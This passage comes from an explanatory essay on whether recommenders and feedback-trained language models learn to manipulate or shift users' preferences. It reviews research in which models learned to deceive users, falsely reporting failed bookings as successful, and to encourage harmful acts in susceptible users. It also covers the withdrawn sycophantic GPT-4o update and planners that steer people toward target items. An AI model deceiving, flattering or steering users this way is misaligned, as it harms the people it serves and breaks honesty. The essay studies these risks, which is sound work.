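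The researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations could change the user, and they made this effect large over 30 items. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep-learning versions that companies use might not. The result is therefore like a larger version of the worked example. It confirms what the objective rewards when people respond this way, but it is weak evidence about what a commercial system would learn from real people.

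Under a different assumption about people, a system can influence them with hardly any strategy. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's tastes and an item's features as arrows of equal length. The angle between the arrows determines how much the person likes the item, on a scale from −1 (complete dislike) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (a perfect match). Each time the person is shown an item, their tastes move towards it if they like it and away from it if they dislike it. Suppose a system keeps showing a user an item they like only slightly, at 0.2, and each showing has a modest pull (a step size of 0.1 in the model). By the paper's equations, the user's liking rises to about 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.99 after 40.

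In this model, a recommender can get a nearly perfect score by finding what someone loves, or by repeating something they mildly like until they love it. The two strategies score about the same, so a system could change people a good deal even if training didn't push it to. The model leaves out boredom, though, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of recommendations that are too similar.

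An operator could also reward a system directly for changing the user. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate political beliefs. Sparr cautions that the work does not prove that anyone does this now or could do it with present methods.

### Why a short horizon is not a guarantee

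*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how the way engineers train or select a system can reintroduce an incentive that depends on γ, even when the system is myopic. This is relevant to feed rankers, most of which are closer to myopic than to far-sighted.

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. With a recommender, existing users may change what they click on, or the mix of users may change. A news site that promotes inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and its predictions will then look more accurate because the remaining readers are easier to predict. An objective can therefore reward a shift in the audience even if no individual changes their mind.

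Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does behave that way. A myopic training method can hide an incentive without removing it, and a seemingly harmless change to the method can reveal it.

In one very simple test, an agent either cooperates or defects in each round, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before. Defecting gains half a point now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so steady defection earns −0.5 per round and steady cooperation earns 0. Cooperation represents steering, since it gives up reward now for a better state later. A learner with γ = 0 should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

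The researchers then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, and the measure of success was still the reward in a single round. Yet with large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. A learner that had happened to cooperate was in a better state at the time of selection, so it scored well and the outer loop copied it.

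In one case, the incentive appeared even without an outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated a round earlier, and it credited that reward to its current action instead of the previous one.

In a toy news recommender, where seeing a topic always increased interest in it, population-based training improved prediction accuracy faster than ordinary training and shifted users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent; at lower accuracies, population-based training shifted interests less than ordinary training. As in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the possibility of changing users was built in, so the finding is about how much they changed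 under different training methods.

Feed companies run a slower outer loop when they test versions of a ranker and choose between them. If each user stays with one version throughout a test, a version that changes its users profitably scores higher as a result. Krueger and colleagues found that rotating learners between environments, so that another learner received the benefit, largely removed the effect in the simple test but not in the news simulation. A company's loop is much weaker than theirs because it compares a few versions over weeks instead of copying winners every few steps. It can reward changes in users that appear during a test, but it is a poor way to find changes that take years.

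### Whose preferences should count

The difficulty remains if a system optimises for people's own judgement of what they see rather than for their clicks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the decision process so that the person's evaluation of an action depends on their state at the time. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently from how they would if the system took no action.

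In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. His total rating is zero after two showings and positive from the third onward, so the policy that maximizes the total over a long enough period is to keep showing them. Yet before the first showing, Bob would never want to see such material, even if he were to become a believer.

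Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases with two user states and an irreversible change from one to the other. Suppose a person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than under any policy that left them unchanged. Then a system that adds up ratings as they occur has an incentive to cause the change, if its horizon is long enough. The worked example meets the same condition, since 0.8 is more than 0.5, although the timing of the change there is random.

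No planning horizon is safe in general. A long horizon allows a system to influence users over many steps and gives it time to make up any reward it loses early on. But it can also make the system account for later losses caused by its influence. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes people trust the site less tomorrow, so a myopic system will choose it and a system with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons.

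They next compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's rating of each moment at that moment | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The rating of everything by the person as they are at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The rating of everything by the person as they were at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or satisfy them at the later person's expense |
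| Natural shifts reward | Ratings by the person they would have become without the system | Cannot help people improve on that course, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, using only policies that leave the person's natural course unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next rating only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
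| Privileged reward | Ratings by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the correct preferences |
| ParetoUD | The best policy among those that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

A system that maximizes initial reward can keep users pursuing goals they no longer want. This weakness is easy to miss, because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system serving that ambition would encourage him to write, even if the life of a poet made him hate being one, and would then keep him writing.

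Their tiny examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Their more lasting point is that the mathematics cannot distinguish good influence from bad. In the worked example, the "narrow state" might be an obsession with conspiracy theories or a new love of chess, and the numbers would be the same. Forbidding all influence would rule out teaching and therapy as well as propaganda, so penalties on preference shift need some standard for which shifts to penalise.

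### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers face a version of the same problem when they train on user ratings. A thumbs-up measures whether someone liked a reply, and a system can get one by answering well, or by pleasing or deceiving the person.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training does in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

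The four settings gave different opportunities to earn undeserved ratings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rated the model well for supporting them. It learned to encourage them.
- In a booking task, the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
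- Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation they enjoyed it if they tried it and then gave better ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the training method relied only on random variation in the model's replies to find unusual strategies. Training could apparently build a harmful strategy out of small changes, each of which earned slightly better ratings.

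The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. When 2 per cent of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from their character descriptions and gave them such encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions marked susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such an explicit label. This model did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users.

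Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce harm in conversation. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the trained model switched from outright lies to subtler attempts to discourage the user from taking the trip.

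Only some of this is evidence for preference shift. In the therapy and political settings, each conversation lasted a single turn, and the model exploited a weakness the user already had. Only in the advice setting, which clearly resembles the worked example, did the model gain from changing what the user did next. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, since trying something harmful always led to a good experience. The study is stronger evidence that a model trained this way will find susceptible people than that it will make people susceptible.

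The users were also simulated, and the researchers had designed their responses to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues reply that the result requires only a small minority of real users to respond this way, which is plausible. They also point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings had similar effects on real people in less serious tasks. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviours, so they were not peculiar to one small model.

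### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related failure with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

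In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how much each change contributed, so this is less clean evidence than the experiments of Williams and colleagues, though it has the advantage of involving real users.

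Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users. This release process was an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues warn about, though the fault was visible within days and arose without any long-term plan.

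Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the episode as one example of models learning to exploit quirks in the people who rate them. The brief responded to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Individual cases like these cannot show whether the April update, or training on ratings in general, was the cause.

In explaining GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In its first statement on the matter, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible response to flattery that people later regret, but it could create a different problem, because a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by making people easier to satisfy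 or more attached to it. Optimizing for the longer term helps if people eventually notice the harm and lower their ratings, but it makes things worse if the system's influence also changes how they judge that influence.

### Would training find the strategy?

Even if an objective rewards influencing people, a system trained on it may not learn to do so, because the gain from slow changes in them may never affect training.

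In the worked example, suppose a company shows one group a single steering item and another group a matched item, then shows everyone 100 matched items. If the steering item moves people with probability 0.2, the steered group finishes about 5.8 clicks per person ahead, and an experiment with about 45 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that lead. If the probability is 0.01, steering still gains clicks overall, but the lead is only 0.1 clicks per person and the experiment would need about 46,000 people in each group. Detecting the immediate loss of 0.2 clicks would take only about 90 people in each group. At this lower probability, a learning algorithm would therefore have strong evidence against the steering item long before it had any in its favour.

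For a platform with billions of users, 46,000 is not many, but the platform would not know in advance which items steer people. Testing 10,000 candidates this way would take 460 million people, and more if different items worked on different kinds of people. Real effects would also fade, overlap and vary from user to user. These figures make it unlikely that a present-day ranker has found, by chance, a slow and subtle way to change its users' tastes.

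So far, systems have learned to shift users' preferences slowly only in simulations whose designers made this possible and rewarded it. The demonstrations with language models involve rewards that arrive within a turn or two, and users' approval of GPT-4o's flattery was also immediate. Williams and colleagues tried training over horizons of up to ten steps, but saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, because training became too unstable. They attribute this to a weak method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which may be right.

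The objection is weaker against a more capable system. Such a system might find more effective ways to change users, so it would need less evidence and could give less weight to later rewards. In the example, raising the chance of changing a user from 0.01 to 0.2 makes the necessary experiment about a thousand times smaller. The system might also need fewer experiments. A current ranker learns about each kind of item largely from people's responses to it. A system with a good general model of people could predict which items were likely to change them and test only those. If the model were accurate enough, the system could work out a slow strategy by planning, without having been rewarded for one in training.

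Greater ability can also weaken the incentive to steer users, because a better system would be better at honest matching. If users clicked on matched items with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, steering at *p* = 0.2 would be worthwhile only when γ was above 0.95. If that click probability were 0.8, steering would never be worthwhile, since users in the narrow state would click no more often than they already did on matched items. A far-sighted system might also predict that people would resent its influence and leave.

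These effects do not predictably cancel out. More capable training should produce a policy closer to the one the objective rewards most, so the noise that protects users from present systems would protect them less. The system would then steer people if it could move them into states that yielded more reward than the best honest service, and if it could recover any reward lost in moving them within its planning horizon. A developer therefore cannot treat a weak system's failure to find such a strategy as evidence that a stronger system trained on the same objective would also fail.

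## Predicting how a person will respond

A ranker has to predict how likely someone is to click on a post. To change someone, a planner has to predict the post's effect, which is the difference between how the person would behave after seeing it and how they would behave after seeing something else. A user model can be accurate at either kind of prediction without being accurate at the other.

### Forecasts and effects

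For people with known characteristics x, the effect of choosing item A over item B is

effect(x) = E[Y | A, x] − E[Y | B, x]

where Y is a later outcome, such as whether the person returns next week, and E is the average over people with those characteristics. The two averages describe what happens when the system picks A or B for such people. That can differ from what happens among people who came across A or B for reasons of their own.

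Suppose a platform can send users a reminder about a new cooking video. The table gives invented percentages of people in three equal-sized groups who watch it, with a model's predictions in brackets.

| Users | Watch without a reminder | Watch with a reminder | Effect of the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily viewers | 80 (77) | 80 (82) | 0 (+5) |
| Occasional viewers | 40 (43) | 46 (44) | +6 (+1) |
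| Rare viewers | 10 (7) | 7 (10) | −3 (+3) |

The model predicts each group's viewing to within three points and ranks the groups perfectly. Yet it would send the reminder first to daily viewers, on whom the reminder has no effect, and it predicts that the reminder will win over rare viewers, whom it annoys. Viewing differs by up to 73 points between groups, while the reminder changes it by no more than six points in any group, so a model can predict viewing very well with almost no information about the effect of reminders.

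A platform's ordinary records make this worse because its ranker decided who saw what. If the ranker showed angry political videos mainly to people already absorbed in politics, the records will show that viewers later click on more politics, even if the videos didn't change anyone. That pattern is useful for forecasting clicks, but it is misleading as evidence of how the videos affect people.

Nobody can directly observe a post's effect on one person, because that person either sees the post or does not. If the effect wears off quickly, researchers can try both options on the same person on different days. They cannot do this with a lasting change of belief, because the change would carry over from the first test into the second.

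The gap between the two skills also appears in real data. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three language models on data from a climate psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions. The models were given each participant's profile and predicted that person's climate beliefs, support for climate policy and environmental action, all on 100-point scales. Their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points of two ordinary regressions fitted to real answers. But their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the regressions.

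Researchers often judge a simulation by how closely its answers resemble real ones. By that measure, the best method in this experiment was to show the models examples from similar respondents, but doing so made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The models also exaggerated how far people act on their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation of them. All three models were small and long outdated, so the study is stronger evidence that matching individuals' answers and predicting effects are different skills than that current systems can't predict effects.

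### Centaur

Some researchers have tried to build a general model of human choice. One such model, Centaur, is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on records of psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) claims in its abstract that Centaur can predict behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". The training data, called Psych-101, describe 160 experiments in ordinary text and include 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants.

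The model described in the preprint *Centaur* (2024) predicts what individuals choose, trial by trial, in laboratory tasks. Most of these tasks concern learning and decision-making; in one, people compare two products using expert ratings. According to the preprint, the model also predicted behaviour accurately in experiments that its creators had left out of training, including some with new cover stories, altered problems or unfamiliar subject matter. The data contain little about participants' personality, age or income, which limits what the model can learn about differences between people.

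Centaur's creators see its success as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports that several cognitive scientists doubt both that the model mimics human thought and that its results generalise. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns and describes the disputed inference that a model that replicates people's behaviour shares some of the mechanisms behind it.

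The doubt about generalisation is more serious for a planner, because a system can exploit a person's habits without thinking as they do, provided its predictions are right. The messages it might try would be unlike laboratory tasks, and a model that had learned the patterns in those tasks without their causes could fail to predict how people would respond. In one test outside the laboratory tasks, researchers used Centaur to imitate specific people answering new survey questions, and it did worse than GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model. They suggest that the reason may be the older Llama model on which Centaur is built, or the way they formatted the questions.

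### Simulated people and digital twins

That test was part of a larger effort to build *digital twins*, language models that receive detailed information about a real person and answer as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were over time.

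The paper's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, to imitate each participant. The researchers withheld the participant's answer to the question they were testing. The survey items below come from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The games involve decisions such as how much money to share with another player.

| Prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
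|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, or the average choice, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Predictions based on facts such as age, race and party were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Using the interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess's accuracy and how consistently participants repeated their own answers. The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the games, where simulated players stayed closer to the most profitable choice than real people did.

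The five experiments tested average responses to an intervention. Across them, the simulated effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. Five experiments are too few to tell how often a simulation would rank the effects correctly.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found less encouraging results for individuals. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. On a measure of how close the answers were, random answers scored 0.629, the full twins 0.748, and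 twins built from demographic facts alone 0.746. The correlation reached at most 0.23 with the other models and settings they tried, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The two studies differ mainly in their questions. Park and colleagues predicted settled attitudes on subjects that often come up when people talk about their lives. They estimate that the interviews state the answers to about one in ten survey items and give some basis for inferring another four in ten. Peng and colleagues showed people new material, which is closer to a planner's task of predicting reactions to things people have not seen before. They also used an older model for their main results, so progress in models may explain part of the difference. Neither study shows whether a twin can predict how its human counterpart would change after reading a message.

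A population's average response is easier to predict in principle than one person's, because errors about individuals can cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulation, small enough to run on a laptop, that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 76.8 per cent for a statistical model using demographics. But errors in the same direction do not cancel out. The average answer of Peng and colleagues' twins was typically so far from the human average that a random sample of about ten people would have given an equally accurate estimate.

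### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models have had more success when researchers ask them directly what an experiment will find, without simulating the participants. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covered 276 experiments from well-known economics papers and reported 78 per cent accuracy, though accuracy was lower for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the papers are well known, their results may have been in the model's training data.

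In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) avoided most of this problem by using only results that first appeared after each model's training data ended. The models read the researchers' plans without web access and forecast the size of each effect. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect from the other papers was used as the forecast. The models also gave wider ranges for the effects they predicted badly.

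An error of 0.053 is less than half of the 0.12 standard deviations by which X's algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events, but it is larger than the 0.03 that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found for hostility between parties. Feeds differ from economic programmes, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. If forecasts about feeds were equally good, a planner could use them to find the strongest influences but would often misrank ordinary ones.

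Vivalt's figures also give some idea of how much a more capable model helps. On the same recent papers, the average squared error, adjusted for noise in the experiments themselves, was 0.0245 for GPT-5.1, 0.0149 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.0145 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.0383 for always predicting no effect. Progress may have slowed between the last two models, though 19 papers are too few to be sure.

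Nearly all of this concerns averages, but personalised influence depends on effects that differ from person to person. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when one thing's effect depends on another, as when a warning about crime persuades anxious people but irritates calm ones. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 per cent of the interactions. GPT-4 is an old model, but one would expect interactions to be harder to predict, since they are usually smaller and researchers have published less about them.

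The size of the errors also varies between settings. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical reader would click on each headline in a large archive of tests from the news site Upworthy. The predictions recovered only 39 per cent of the real effect of changing a headline. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, simulated effects were several times too large. A planner could not correct both errors by multiplying all its predictions by the same factor.

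### What greater intelligence could fix

Some of these mistakes occur because the model makes poor use of information it already has. In the study by Peng and colleagues, twins gave less varied answers than people for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and simulated players were too rational even when the model had read two hours of conversation with the real player. A more capable model could in principle correct such faults. Park and colleagues reduced several of them by training a smaller open model on other participants' interviews and answers. Its survey accuracy reached 75.2 per cent, although it was still poor at the games. Part of this improvement came from extra data about how other people had answered the same questions, so it is not evidence about the effect of intelligence alone.

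Other mistakes come from missing facts. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a scientific competition whose results appeared in 2020, many research teams received the same detailed survey data on several thousand American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. They used it to predict outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Even the best entries predicted poorly, and complex machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

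Possible reasons include that a survey can miss a kind neighbour or a landlord's plan to sell the building, and that some of what matters had not happened yet when the children were nine. A more capable model can infer some missing facts from others. For example, Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentions being a student, from which the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. But it cannot infer a fact that left no trace in the data. How much relevant information a language model already holds also depends on the subject. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measured how much survey data a language model's general knowledge could replace in a long-running American study of household finances. It found that the model held considerable information about some economic variables and much less about others.

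The Challenge is weaker evidence against a planner than it may seem, because forecasting someone's life is different from influencing it. A doctor cannot predict which patients will catch flu this winter, but she knows that vaccination lowers the risk. A system could likewise shift a population's opinions without being able to predict what any one person will end up believing. Steering a particular person towards a particular belief over several years would be harder, because it would require knowing what else will happen to them, and prediction errors can grow with every step.

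Chance limits how accurately any system can predict a person's responses, however intelligent it is and however much data it has, but it is hard to say where that limit lies. A model could be more accurate than the 79.5 per cent agreement between participants' own answers two weeks apart. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time and departs from it at random. Two rounds of answers would agree only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that knew everyone's usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. Some apparent randomness also has causes, such as a bad night's sleep, that a phone might detect.

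People may also change their behavior once they know that a system is modelling them. Someone who learns that a feed treats lingering as interest may start scrolling quickly past posts they are ashamed of enjoying. A better model could predict this change too. Accurate prediction becomes impossible only when the system tells a person its predictions and they always do the opposite. Feeds seldom announce their predictions, so this gives users little protection. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, twins were more likely than real people to choose content strategically to influence later recommendations, so people may game their feeds less than a language model would predict.

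### Learning effects from experiments on users

The main thing a model lacks for influencing people is a record of what happens to similar people when the system does something different. A platform can produce this record by randomizing some of its choices. When two posts are both suitable for a user, it picks one at random, records the probability of each choice and later measures an outcome. If it showed a post to only one in ten people of some kind, it counts each of their outcomes ten times so that they represent the whole group. As in the feed experiments, randomization makes the groups comparable, so the ranker's usual choices no longer distort the result.

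Learning how effects differ between people takes many more users than learning the average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a post's average effect of 0.12 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 2,200 people, half of whom see the post. If the post moves one half of the population by 0.15 and the other half by 0.09, the average is the same, but detecting the difference between the halves takes about 35,000 people. Few academics could recruit that many, but a platform with a billion users could run thousands of such experiments at once on separate users.

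A longer browsing history cannot replace these experiments. It describes the person more fully, which improves x in the formula, but it does not show what they would have done if the feed had shown them something else. If the ranker always gave a certain kind of video to lonely users, ten more years of records would still contain no lonely users who went without it.

More description also seems to bring diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each interview, survey accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. After seeing examples of similar people, Li and Ji's models matched individuals better but predicted effects less well. Experimental results helped much more in the Upworthy data. Spotify's engineers used real headline tests to train a machine-learning model to correct GPT-4o-mini's predictions. On tests the model had not seen, the corrected average effect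 was within sampling error of the real one, while a simpler linear correction failed. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a language model also predicted the outcomes of a simulated auction far better once it had a causal model fitted to experimental results.

A browsing history is still useful when combined with experiments. To choose a message for someone it had never experimented on, a planner would need experiments to learn which posts work on which kinds of people, and the person's browsing history to learn which kind they are.

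Experiments measure only the outcomes a platform records, mostly clicks and return visits. To learn about beliefs, the platform has to survey people or have a chatbot ask them. Slow effects take as long to appear in an experiment as outside one. The results are also a less reliable guide to things the platform hasn't tried. Spotify warns that a correction learned from past tests becomes less trustworthy the more a new intervention differs from those tested, and that nobody can check the correction in advance for something entirely new.

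General forecasting ability would help most with new material, where it could narrow down what to test. If forecasts could rule out nine in ten of the 10,000 candidate items in the earlier example without discarding the effective ones, the search would take 46 million people instead of 460 million. Spotify already recommends using language models to filter out weak ideas for ordinary product changes before testing the rest on people. The same procedure would work for a system looking for ways to change its users.

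## Planning a sequence of influences

A system that can predict the effect of every item still has to decide which one to show first, and the best first item may achieve little by itself. A planner finds such items by setting a target state, simulating sequences of actions that might lead to it, and taking the first action of the best sequence. It then observes what the person does and plans again from the new situation.

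### From a tent to a telescope

Suppose a video app's goal is to interest a user in astronomy. The user watches camping videos and has never watched anything about space. The table gives a hypothetical user model's predictions for four ways to start.

| First video | Chance the user watches it | What the app shows next | Chance the user ends up watching the astronomy lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another camping trip | 60% | The astronomy lecture | 5% |
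| The astronomy lecture | 5% | Nothing further | 5% |
| Photographing a campsite at night | 30% | Photographing the Milky Way, then the lecture | 9% |
| Finding constellations from a tent | 40% | Watching a meteor shower, then the lecture | 12% |

On the last two routes, a user who watches the first video has a 50 per cent chance of watching the second, and one who watches the second has a 60 per cent chance of watching the lecture. A myopic ranker shows another camping trip each day. A planner starts with the constellations because that route most often leads to the lecture, even though the user is less likely to watch them than another camping trip.

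If the user skips the constellations, a fixed plan still moves on to the meteor shower, which probably won't appeal to someone who has just skipped something about the night sky. A system that replans can switch to photography instead. If the two routes fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 20 per cent.

Feedback matters more as plans get longer. If each step goes as predicted with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a fixed ten-step plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Suppose instead that the system can detect a failed step and retry it, and that a failure leaves the person where they were. With time for twelve attempts in total, it completes all ten steps with probability 0.89, because up to two attempts can fail.

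Those assumptions are generous. A user who notices the pushing may leave, which rules out a second attempt. If the user model is wrong about someone, the next attempt is likely to fail for the same reason as the last. The system also has to detect when an attempt has failed. A feed records a skipped video immediately, but someone can change their mind about an issue without changing what they click on.

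### Recommenders that plan a path

Researchers have already built recommenders of this kind for films, music, games and books. In *Influential Recommender System*, Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) gave a recommender a target item that a user had not chosen, and it generated a sequence of up to 20 items leading to that target. In their example, the system leads a viewer of *Inception* and *The Matrix* to the romance *The Notebook* through James Cameron's *Avatar*, which includes a love story, and his romance *Titanic*.

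Ordinary rankers reached the target between 0 and 0.6 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues also adapted these rankers to choose, at each step, whichever of their top 50 suggestions was closest to the target. The best of the adapted rankers reached it 6 per cent of the time for music and 7 per cent for films. A network trained with the target as an input reached it 14.2 per cent of the time for music and 25.9 per cent for films.

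These percentages count sequences that contain the target, and the test assumed that users accepted every item along the way. To estimate whether interest in the target had grown, the researchers used another recommender as a simulated user. The film a real person watched next was among that recommender's top 20 guesses only 26 per cent of the time, and for music the figure was 5 per cent.

A more recent system learns its paths by reinforcement learning. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) rewards a recommender both for items that the simulated user would probably accept and for increasing that user's interest in the target. Under standard training, every extra item earned a little reward on average, so the system learned to produce nearly identical paths of the maximum length for everyone. After the researchers subtracted the average reward per item and made other corrections, it produced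 paths of about four items for films.

One of their tests isolates the benefit of comparing sequences. Before any reinforcement learning, a single sequence from the system multiplied a simulated film viewer's probability of accepting the target by about 3 on average. When the researchers sampled ten sequences for each viewer and kept the one with the greatest simulated effect, the average multiplier was about 29. The increase came from simulating more sequences before choosing one, since the system was the same in both cases.

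Some of that gain is probably illusory, because a search for the sequence with the greatest predicted effect also finds sequences whose effects the user model overestimates. Hou and colleagues tested their trained system on simulated users not used in its training. The figures in the table are average multiples of the original probability, calculated from the paper's logarithmic scores.

| Items | Simulated user from training | A different simulated user |
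|---|---|---|
| Films | 17 | 12 |
| Books | 20 | 6 |
| Video games | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The researchers conclude that the strategy transfers, and it did beat the rival methods on both simulators, but its gain for games nearly vanished on the second. Differences between the simulators may explain part of the drop, because most rival methods also scored lower on games with the second one. If a planner loses this much when it moves from one simulator to another, there is good reason to doubt its predictions about real people. With real people, it would also need to replan, while Hou and colleagues' system writes the whole path in advance.

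The stated purpose of this research is commercial. Hou and colleagues give the example of a streaming service that has bought a jazz catalogue and needs listeners for it. *Influential Recommender System* includes an estimate of each user's "impressionability", so that it can move easily led people toward the target faster. The same method could be used for targets other than jazz.

### Steering choices in the laboratory

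Planned influence has also worked on real people, though only in very simple tasks. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to imitate people's choices in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards a goal. Training the adversary took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with live participants. They then used the adversary on new people, recruited online.

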